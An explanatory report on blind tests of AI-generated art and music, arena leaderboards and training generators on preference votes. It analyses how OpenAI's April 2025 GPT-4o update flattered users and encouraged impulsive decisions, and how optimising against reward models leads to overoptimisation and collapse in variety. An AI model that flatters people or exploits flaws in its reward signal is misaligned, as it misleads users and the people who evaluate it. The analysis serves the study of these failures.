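Chen and colleagues also analysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which some readers guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each poem and others were told. Those who guessed gave higher ratings to poems they thought were human-written than to poems they thought were AI-made. This gap was about as large as the effect of telling readers who the author was. Belief about authorship could therefore explain the whole link between guesses and ratings, though the similar sizes do not prove that it does.

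### What a blind test tells its raters

Raters in a discrimination test usually learn beforehand that a machine made some of the works. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* varied this instruction. All 178 listeners heard AI-generated instrumental excerpts, and each was randomly assigned one of three introductions.

| What listeners believed | Listeners | Average liking (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI composed the music | 56 | 2.88 |
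| The music came from film soundtracks | 63 | 3.18 |
| Humans composed some and AI the rest, and they had to guess which | 59 | 2.87 |

The listeners in a blind test liked the music no more than those who knew that it was AI-made. A researcher who had run only those two groups might have concluded that labels make no difference, even though merely mentioning AI could have lowered both scores. But the third group's film label may have raised its ratings, since people often have fond associations with film music, and that group also had an extra task. No group heard the music without an introduction, so nobody can tell which scores were unusual.

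The researchers conclude that listeners' attitudes, rather than the introductions, largely explain the film label's advantage over the AI label. After they adjusted for attitudes to AI and other traits, the advantage fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.07). The conclusion is doubtful, because random assignment should have given the groups similar attitudes, and most of the original estimate remained after the adjustment. Listeners also answered the attitude questions after hearing the music, so the introductions could have influenced their answers.

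A warning about AI could lower ratings by prompting people to look for flaws. A rater who is looking for a machine may treat a strange rhyme as an error, when someone reading the same rhyme in an anthology might accept it as the poet's style. In The UCSD Guardian's *Can you tell AI music from human music?* (2026), a researcher describes playing melodies to an audience in a San Diego bar, where people who were sure they had spotted the AI had picked human composers. Neither the bar session nor the experiment with film labels measured what people listened for, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

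van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, avoided the warning altogether in one of two experiments. They paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with similar pictures by DALL-E 2. The 127 people in the first experiment heard nothing about AI and chose the picture they liked more, which was the AI one more than half the time. Another 137 people learned that a computer had generated one picture in each pair, and they identified it slightly more often than chance.

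The AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the ones that the second group most easily recognised as AI work. Chen and colleagues found that people usually take their own favourites for human work, but the two findings need not conflict, because in this study different people judged the pictures' appeal and guessed their origin. A feature that viewers enjoy when they have no reason to think of AI may seem suspicious to viewers who are looking for AI. The second group never said which pictures they liked, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning would have changed people's preferences.

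### The share of AI works that raters expect

Raters' answers also depend on how many AI works they expect. Suppose that a rater believes a share p of the works to be AI-made. The way to make the fewest mistakes is to answer "AI" when the evidence from the work outweighs the initial odds against AI, which are (1 − p)/p. In signal detection terms, this puts the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

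where ln is the natural logarithm. A rater who expects equal numbers has a criterion of zero. A rater with a d′ of 1 who expects 80 per cent AI works has a criterion of about −1.4. If the test really contains equal numbers, that rater will call 97 per cent of the AI works and 81 per cent of the human works AI-made, and will score 58 per cent instead of 69. The shift is greater when d′ is small, so expectations matter most when the works are hardest to tell apart.

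Real raters do not follow this rule exactly. In a test with photographs in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people began by calling 63 per cent of images fake, but this leaning shrank after a few images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), trainees studied 50 AI images and only seven real ones. After training, their d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved towards "AI" by only 0.12, a shift that could be due to chance. However, the mixture in a lesson need not match the mixture in the test.

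Raters can be wrong about their own leanings, so asking about them is not a safe substitute for measuring them. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70 per cent of one group and 89 per cent of another said they tended to choose "AI-generated" when undecided. But before seeing labelled examples, participants recognised 78 per cent of real images and only 42 per cent of AI images, which amounts to a leaning towards answering "real".

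None of these tests used art, and no experiment on art seems to have varied only the stated share of AI works. The size of the effect on listeners or readers is therefore unknown.

### A prejudice or part of the value

Grassini and Koivisto ask how people's bias against AI products could be reduced. The bias seems most clearly a prejudice when the label makes people misjudge the work. Someone who hears an uneven rhythm that is not in the recording has made a mistake, whatever they think of AI. An AI label can also harm human composers, since Shank and colleagues' listeners gave human music lower ratings because they falsely believed AI had composed it. When people compare two chatbots' instructions for repairing a tap, the models' names are irrelevant and hiding them is sensible.

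Art may be different, because people have always cared about where it comes from. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, information about an artist's intentions, thinking and skill also changes how people judge human art. For people without expertise in art, it raises understanding and interest more than pleasure. In a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, listeners enjoyed a song less after reading that its singer had mistreated people, even though they had heard the song correctly. A condolence letter can likewise lose its value when the recipient learns that a program wrote it, even though the words are the same.

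On this view, the listeners in Wu and Holmes's experiment had a reason to respond differently, because they thought that music with the AI label was meant to express less. If imagining a story is partly an attempt to follow what a composer means, it makes sense to try less hard when there seems to be no composer. Some objections to AI art have nothing to do with how it sounds or looks. One listener in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists", and *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that the resistance goes deeper than worries about jobs and copyright, to people's ideas of what art is.

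A defender of the prejudice reading can point out that the effect is unreliable. If people valued who made the music, the label should matter for pop and electronic music as well as for Mozart. He and Sun also describe experiments in which people's stated resistance to AI songs weakened once they had heard some, as a prejudice might. But a person can reasonably care who wrote a string quartet and not who made the music in a lift, and some reluctance to endorse the AI songs remained. Persistence doesn't settle the matter either. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the penalty for AI writing is very hard to overcome, which could be true of a stubborn prejudice or of a settled value.

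The two readings probably apply to different parts of the same rating. Researchers could separate them by telling people how the label had changed their answers and letting them revise. A listener who had complained of a wrong note that wasn't there should withdraw the complaint, but one who objects to training AI on artists' work without their consent would have no reason to change anything. A blind test is therefore suitable for comparing rhythm, clarity or technical finish, but a blind rating of how much a work is worth to its audience may omit something the audience cares about.

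People may still imagine a maker when they aren't told who made a work. Among the listeners who had to guess in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, songs that sounded more human also got higher liking ratings, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of this may reflect quality, but blind ratings can also rise or fall depending on the maker people guess. Even people who hear nothing about AI may assume that they are looking at human art, as van Hees and colleagues' first group probably did. That group preferred the AI pictures, but might not have if they had known that AI made them. Wu and Holmes point out that passing off AI art as human could make it more meaningful to its audience while depriving the people whose work the AI learned from of credit and payment.

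## Preference votes as rankings of AI systems

Since 2023, websites called arenas have run continuous blind preference tests. A visitor types a prompt, sees or hears the responses of two unnamed AI systems, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a public ranking. Developers advertise their places in these rankings. In August 2026, for example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a 79-point gain over the company's previous image generator.

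Arenas avoid the main weakness of the Oregon contest, which was that it had only three pieces. Almost every vote concerns a new pair of works, so the sample of works grows with the number of voters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of about 128,000 votes on chat models, notes that different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. But arenas have their own problems with prompts, voters and selection.

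### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would be unfair, because some systems face stronger opponents than others. Most arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single number, its rating. If systems A and B have ratings a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two systems with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote. The arena's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so arenas usually convert the ratings to a chess-like scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The formula works with these ratings if the gap is first multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576.

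In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking of systems that make songs with vocals, had Suno v6 in first place with 1144 points and Google's Lyria 3.5 in fifth with 1051. On the chess scale, a gap of 93 points means that listeners would choose Suno v6 in 63 per cent of votes between the two, and Lyria 3.5 in the other 37 per cent. Suno v6 led the second-placed system by 12 points, which corresponds to winning 52 per cent of votes.

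A rating only compares systems with each other, so an arena with ten terrible systems would still have a winner. The formula cannot record that a voter thought both works were bad. It also assumes that a single ranking fits everybody. If system A wins 70 per cent of votes on pop songs and 30 per cent on jazz, it wins 58 per cent of all votes when 70 per cent of the prompts ask for pop, but only 42 per cent when 70 per cent ask for jazz. Whoever supplies the prompts can therefore determine which system wins.

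### Prompts, voters and seconds of listening

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site run from Carnegie Mellon University where users compare music generated by AI systems. A language model, GPT-4o, first rejects prompts that mention copyrighted music or real artists, and identifies whether the user wants vocals or a particular length. The site then picks two suitable systems at random. It delivers both tracks at the same time, so that users cannot recognise a system by its speed, and hides the length of each track. Users must play at least four seconds of each track before they can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad".

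The prompts are realistic because users ask for music they want, but Kim, Chi and colleagues expect these users to be disproportionately Americans and AI enthusiasts. Users who choose a winner are rewarded with a download of that track, so someone with no preference may pick one at random instead of declaring a tie. These random votes pull every win rate towards 50 per cent without favouring any system.

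Four seconds is long enough to notice a hiss or the wrong genre, but too short to learn how a song develops. The Bach contests had the same problem with much longer excerpts. Many users listen for longer than the minimum, but the median listening time for the first track is three times that for the second, according to *Music Arena*, a set of conference slides by Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025). If the order is random, no system gains from this on average, but in many votes users are comparing a track they have got to know with one they have barely heard.

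*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that annotators comparing pairs of AI-made clips played each clip for a median of only 13.5 seconds, and treats this as enough for a meaningful judgement. That may be true for judging sound quality, but it is doubtful for judging musical form.

A single vote can combine several judgments, as in one battle that Kim, Chi and colleagues print in full. The prompt asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself. Riffusion's FUZZ produced a track of 192 seconds and ACE-Step one of 30 seconds. The voter played all of ACE-Step's track and at most 49 seconds of Riffusion's, chose Riffusion's, and explained that the other was of lower quality "and shorter". The tracks' lengths were hidden, but the voter could hear ACE-Step's song stop after half a minute. The voter also liked the losing song's lyrics, which GPT-4o had written because ACE-Step cannot write its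 own. The voter therefore judged sound, length and the words of a third company's model, but the ranking records only one win for Riffusion.

Music Arena publishes its data regularly. *TuneJury* (2026) describes a reward model, a program that scores music as listeners would, trained partly on 699 of the arena's votes. The arena is still small. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) used 6,080 of its clips, enough for about 3,000 head-to-head comparisons. If ten systems appeared equally often in these, each system's rating would have a margin of error of roughly 28 points.

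Artificial Analysis now lets visitors vote on music but counts only the votes of "validated private evaluators", according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. An earlier version of its *Instrumental Leaderboard* relied on blind votes by users, and the voting page, *Music Arena Leaderboard*, asked them to listen for five seconds. The change keeps out pranksters and fans of one company. But the methodology does not explain who the evaluators are or how they are validated, so readers know even less about whose taste the ranking reflects.

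Artificial Analysis says its new minimum listening time of ten seconds makes preferences reflect the overall output rather than a first impression, but its tracks last about three minutes, so ten seconds is only about an eighteenth of the song. Its other precautions are more convincing. The company adjusts all tracks to a similar loudness and generates one track per prompt, so nobody can submit the best of several attempts.

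### Private tests of many versions

Developers can also select among whole models. The best-known arena compares the written answers of chat models. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of its battles and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names, then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 such versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

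When a company tests many versions of a model and reports the best score, that score is too high for the same reason as when someone picks the best of many poems. But here only part of the gain is luck, which arises because a score based on a limited number of votes may be higher than the model deserves. The rest is real, because the versions differ and the company learns which one these voters like most.

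To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 35, so the versions probably differed in their appeal to voters.

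Arena replied that the scores for the identical copies did not conflict because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism. If chance can separate identical models by 17 points, a company that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from chance, while a company with one entry has to accept its score.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena rightly objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions, and the 100-point gain implies about 65. Nobody outside Meta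 knows the standard deviation for its 27 versions.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Luck alone would add roughly that much, since a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would be expected to score about 14 points too high. The estimate therefore excludes the gain from choosing a version that voters really prefer, which Arena considers legitimate because a good test should help developers find their best model.

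Whether the gain matters depends on the claim, as with the hand-picked GPT-2 poems. It is harmless in a ranking of available models, but anyone who uses the ranking to compare companies is comparing one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, responded to the dispute by arguing that secret scores deprive the public of evidence about how well a company usually does, and that rewarding the highest score encourages companies to game the ranking.

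The version that wins votes may also differ from the one that people can use. In April 2025 Meta publicised the arena score of a Llama 4 model that was not the version it had released. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the released version to the arena and promised to change its rules.

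Both sides of the dispute have a stake in it. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its models in the arena. According to its *FAQ*, Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, some of whose models it also ranks.

### How the rules changed

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals but not the central one. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of a model tested in secret as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. If Arena pools the old and new votes, a 14-point bonus due to luck in 3,000 early votes falls to about eight points after 2,000 new ones.

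Arena also addressed the Llama 4 problem. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. The usual defence of private testing is that developers would test fewer unfinished models if every failure became public. Arena could address this concern by publishing how many versions were tested for each public score, while keeping the withdrawn versions' scores private. Readers could then allow for selection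 themselves.

Arena now removes votes by people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name, since those votes are no longer blind, but this filter cannot catch users who recognise a model by its style. In July 2025 such conversations made up less than 4 per cent of the total, and Arena discarded about 10 per cent because of repeated prompts.

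In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted with a battle between two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now corrects for both tendencies. The new votes also raised the share of long and difficult questions and of programming prompts, so models could gain or lose points without having changed.

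Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, list live arenas among several responses to unreliable automatic measures and conclude that no standard protocol for evaluating generated music has emerged.

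### Long answers and style control

Voters on chat arenas tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. A developer can therefore gain votes by changing how a model presents its answers, even if their content stays the same. Arena's remedy, called style control, adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form,

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γx)))

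where x measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ is the effect of that difference, which the software estimates from the votes together with the ratings.

Suppose that x is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and that γ is 0.3. If two models are equally good but A always writes more, A wins 57 per cent of the votes. The ordinary model rates A 52 points higher. Style control attributes the extra votes to length and gives the two models the same rating.

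This works only if length is irrelevant to quality, which is often untrue. A full answer to a hard question needs more words than an evasion, so the correction can remove votes that a model deserved. Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone how much of γ comes from a bias toward length and how much from a reasonable preference for complete answers. They could separate the two by padding some answers without adding content and showing the padded and original versions to different people. Style control also corrects only for features that researchers have chosen to measure, so a model keeps the votes it gains through unmeasured features such as flattery or unwarranted certainty.

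The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default in its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. For text, search, and questions about images and documents, it now publishes rankings with and without style control. According to its data guide, Arena ranks image and video generators only without style control.

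Image rankings would be much harder to correct for style. Users of Arena's image ranking compare two pictures made from the same prompt, and since February 2026 Arena has filtered out vague prompts and also ranked the generators by type of picture. A program could easily measure brightness, contrast or the amount of detail, but a glowing sunset that one viewer dismisses as a gimmick may be exactly what another likes about the picture, so removing the effect of style could remove much of what people were voting on. Artificial Analysis can equalise the loudness of songs with less controversy because listeners can turn up the volume anyway.

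Single votes also don't measure repetition across a system's outputs. Alexander thought that people who hated AI art might be tired of seeing the same style everywhere. A voter who sees only two pictures can't get tired of either, so a generator that makes the same attractive picture every time could win every comparison. Kim, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that votes on music may similarly reward quality more than diversity and make systems sound more alike.

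### Which human music the AI beat

Public arenas compare AI systems with one another, so first place doesn't show how a system compares with people. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared twelve AI models, the best of them from 2024, with one another and with songs by independent artists from the Jamendo collection. More than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 heard pairs of ten-second clips and chose the one they preferred. They compared each pair of sources 100 times, treating the human songs as a thirteenth source.

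Three commercial models, two versions of Suno and one of Udio, ranked above the human songs. The published table of Bradley–Terry ratings leaves out Jamendo, but Bradley–Terry software normally sets the average rating to zero. That would put Jamendo at about 0.50, which agrees with the reported ranking. The last column of the table below applies the formula to this estimate.

| Source | Rating | Implied win rate against Jamendo |
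|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 1.18 | 66% |
| Suno v3 | 0.96 | 61% |
| Udio | 0.58 | 52% |
| Jamendo (human) | about 0.50 | – |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | 0.29 | 45% |
| MusicGen Large | 0.10 | 40% |
| AudioLDM 2 Large | −1.37 | 13% |

Suno's lead is clear, but Udio's is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Even Suno v3.5 would have lost to the human song in a third of comparisons.

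The way the clips were chosen put some music at a disadvantage. Many of the models could produce only short instrumentals, so Grötschla and colleagues cut everything to ten seconds. From the longer tracks, both human and AI, they took the passage with the most energy, to avoid silence. A song that builds slowly to its loudest moment loses the build-up, and a song whose appeal lies in a quiet verse is judged on a different passage. They don't mention adjusting the loudness. They say the AI tracks were restricted to instrumentals but don't say this about the human tracks, so some of the human clips may have included singing.

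Recording quality may explain part of Suno's lead. Lerch and colleagues warn that inexperienced listeners who are asked about quality may confuse the quality of the music with that of the recording. An independent artist may have recorded a good song at home with one microphone, while Suno produces a polished mix every time. This may not matter to someone who wants pleasant music for a video, but a test of whether Suno composes better than people would have to control for recording quality, for example by having the same musicians record both sets of songs.

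The choice of Jamendo matters still more. A random sample from this free catalogue represents the typical song that an independent artist uploads, but people rarely listen to random uploads. They hear songs that critics, friends and other listeners have already selected, and these are likely to be much harder to beat than the catalogue's average song. Using hits instead would have been a kind of cherry-picking, and listeners who recognised them might have voted based on their memories.

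The right human sample depends on the claim being tested. To test whether AI can replace stock music, researchers should use tracks that customers of a stock library buy. To test whether it can match professional songwriters, they could use professionals' finished but unreleased songs, which listeners could not recognise. The Jamendo result supports the narrower claim that young listeners preferred ten seconds of Suno to ten seconds of a typical independent song.

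Adding human music to a live arena would be harder, because no songwriter can answer a user's prompt in half a minute. The site would have to search a catalogue for an existing song that roughly fits, and a user who had asked for Celtic punk about a website would prefer the AI's song because it kept to the subject. Grötschla and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the description from listeners when asking which clip they preferred, but an arena cannot do this because its voters write the prompts.

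## Preference votes as a training signal

Researchers can also use the votes that rank AI systems to train them. They collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a model to predict such choices, and then adjust a generator until its outputs score well with that model. In music, Modrzejewski and colleagues trace this method to MusicRL, a 2024 system, and say the method is increasingly common as a stage after the main training.

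### From votes to a trained generator

The process starts with pairs. Two outputs answer the same prompt, and a person picks one. Researchers call the winner "chosen" and the loser "rejected". They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number r, the reward. Fitting means making this loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

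The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but each output has its own score, so the reward model can also rate works that nobody has voted on. If it scores the chosen song 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability of the actual vote is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected song 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they change the network most. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this loss for Alibaba's song generator and trained separate reward models for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit to the prompt.

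The reward obscures disagreement among raters. If 70 per cent of them prefer one song to another, the loss is smallest when the songs' rewards differ by 0.85, whether everyone leaned slightly towards the first song or 70 per cent loved it and 30 per cent hated it.

In the last step, the generator produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Many methods include a penalty for straying from the original generator, so that training maximises

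average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the generator on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

Reward models predict votes imperfectly. The reward model in *TuneJury* agreed with the human choice on 71 per cent of 2,035 pairs it had not trained on. Much of the shortfall comes from the votes themselves. When two of the paper's authors judged 30 pairs from Music Arena blind, they matched the original votes only 19 and 21 times. More worryingly, the model underrated real music in a separate collection with five sources. Human raters gave real music the highest marks for musicality, but the model ranked it third, behind two versions of the AI system MusicGen.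 Few of the model's training pairs included real music.

### Why an error matters more in training

Flawed votes in a listening test give a wrong measure of a system, but training on those votes changes the system itself. When arena voters favour long answers, for example, style control can correct the ranking using the same votes. If a company trains on those votes, the reward model scores longer answers higher, and the generator starts to write longer answers. Recalculating the ranking can't undo this, so the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one.

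Training also leads to works unlike any that the raters saw. The items in a test are fixed, but training shifts the generator's output towards whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose the raters compared dull pictures with moderately bright ones and usually chose the brighter. The reward model may keep giving higher scores to brighter pictures, however bright they get, and training will then push the generator towards overexposed pictures that the same raters would have rejected.

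### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had recognised a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so it probably amplified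 the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so the votes are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model, and the results suggested that people liked the update. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. Expert testers were not asked to check for flattery either. Some said that the model felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable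 results despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same thing as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up for flattery during training, they will probably do so during the trial as well. The trial may have measured users' immediate reactions accurately, but a month of flattering answers may lead someone into a bad decision even if each one is pleasant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published in the days after the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback without considering how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

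Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model tailoring its answers to exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. This can happen without any intention, because training makes flattering answers more frequent if they get higher rewards.

The episode resembles the split between general and expert readers of AI prose. In both cases, many untrained people approved, while a few trained people noticed something that didn't show up in the totals. But the literary experts could point to the same weak similes, whereas OpenAI's testers had an impression they could not yet explain. OpenAI could also say what its users had overlooked, because its Model Spec discourages flattery, but no comparable document settles whether a story should show or tell.

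The consequences differ too. A reader who enjoys a banal poem loses very little, but someone who gets enthusiastic support for a reckless plan may suffer harm. Flattery also works on the person it addresses, and a ChatGPT user is judging an answer about their own idea, while a reader comparing two imitations of a novelist has no personal stake in either.

Hindsight makes the testers look more reliable than the evidence warrants. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. If they had complained about most of those versions, their complaint about this one would have carried little information.

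### A piano model trained for enjoyment

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small piano-music generator to raise its enjoyment score from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a model fitted to people's ratings of ten-second clips. In each of 200 rounds, the generator produced 64 short pieces, a program played them on a sampled piano, and training favoured those with the highest predicted enjoyment. The run took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

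The researchers then asked fourteen members of a computer science department to rate unlabelled ten-second excerpts, half from before the training and half from after. On a scale from 1 to 10, the trained model's excerpts scored about 1.22 points higher (p = 0.002), after adjusting for differences between listeners and between prompts. The trained model's pieces had more notes, more contrast in loudness and fewer gaps. Some of the gain may come from removing obvious failures, since the original model sometimes left beats empty or wrote only a few notes.

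When Jonason and colleagues trained their generator for 1,000 rounds and removed the penalty for straying from the original version, its scores rose but its pieces became more alike. Overlaying 1,000 of these pieces revealed distinct patterns, whereas varied pieces would have blurred together. The team reports no listening test of these versions, so it is unclear from the scores whether people would have enjoyed any single piece less.

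The scorer has weaknesses that such training could exploit. The same ten pieces scored from 5.35 to 6.60 for enjoyment depending only on which sampled piano played them. Jonason and colleagues used one piano throughout, so their generator could raise its score only by changing the notes. A system that produces finished audio could gain as much by changing the sound. The scorer also processes only ten seconds of audio, so training on it cannot reward a theme that returns after a minute. After training, many of the generator's pieces outscored recordings by professional pianists, which the researchers take as evidence of the scorer's limits.

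Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, ran a larger human test on music generated from written prompts. They used three automatic scorers, one of them from Audiobox, to choose 90,000 pairs, then trained two existing generators on those pairs with DPO. Raters compared the original and trained versions on 100 prompts, with five votes on each. The trained version's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points (±12) for the smaller generator and 17 (±10) for the larger one. If ties are split evenly, the trained versions won about 63 and 58 per cent of comparisons.

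Both generators' outputs also moved further from real music. Fréchet audio distance, which compares the statistics of generated and reference recordings, rose from 2.70 to 6.47 for the smaller generator and from 4.96 to 11.26 for the larger. The music may not have got worse. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the measure correlates weakly with human preferences, and the reference set included some poor recordings. But the distance also more than doubled in a test against a high-quality collection, so poor references cannot explain all of the increase. The measure does not show whether the outputs became more like one another.

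### Pictures that grow alike

Image generators show the loss of variety more clearly. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, examined generators trained on HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to human choices between pictures. Training raised the reward, but the pictures converged on similar faces and layouts and a smooth, glossy, often overexposed look. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, and the reward model gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture that a person had scored low.

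*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the convergence in style to scoring each picture separately, which means the reward cannot penalize a picture for resembling others. If training continues without a penalty for straying from the original model, only the style with the highest average reward survives.

Training on preference votes can turn a slight preference among raters into almost exclusive use of one style if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small. Suppose that a generator uses three styles equally often and that raters prefer style A to style B in 55 per cent of votes and to style C in 62 per cent. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then 0.2 above B's and 0.5 above C's. Training with the KL penalty makes each style's final share proportional to its old share multiplied by exp(reward/β).

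| Strength of the penalty | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, a style that wins 55 votes out of 100 against its closest rival makes up seven eighths of the output. As in the arenas, the raters voted only on pairs, not on how often each style should appear.

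Chen, Hu and colleagues try to correct the reward itself. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, bringing the score closer to human judgement. Their method learns a similar adjustment, freezes it, and trains the generator on the adjusted score. They report more variety than rival methods and higher human preference. They measured variety with their own benchmark of 3,200 prompts, which ask for particular faces, styles, layouts and lighting. The benchmark tests whether a generator can still produce a style on request, not how varied its pictures are when the prompt leaves the style open.

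### How far to push a reward model

An older experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured what happens as training pushes harder on a reward. Collecting enough human votes would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

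The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − bd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The table uses made-up values, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

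| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues derived the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the generator instead of choosing among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. More votes and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

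Random error alone would not produce the fall. If a reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then

expected gain in quality = gain in reward × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the error in the reward have equal variances, half of any gain in reward is real, and a higher reward still means higher quality on average. A falling gold score therefore points to another kind of error, such as a rule that holds for ordinary answers but fails for extreme ones.

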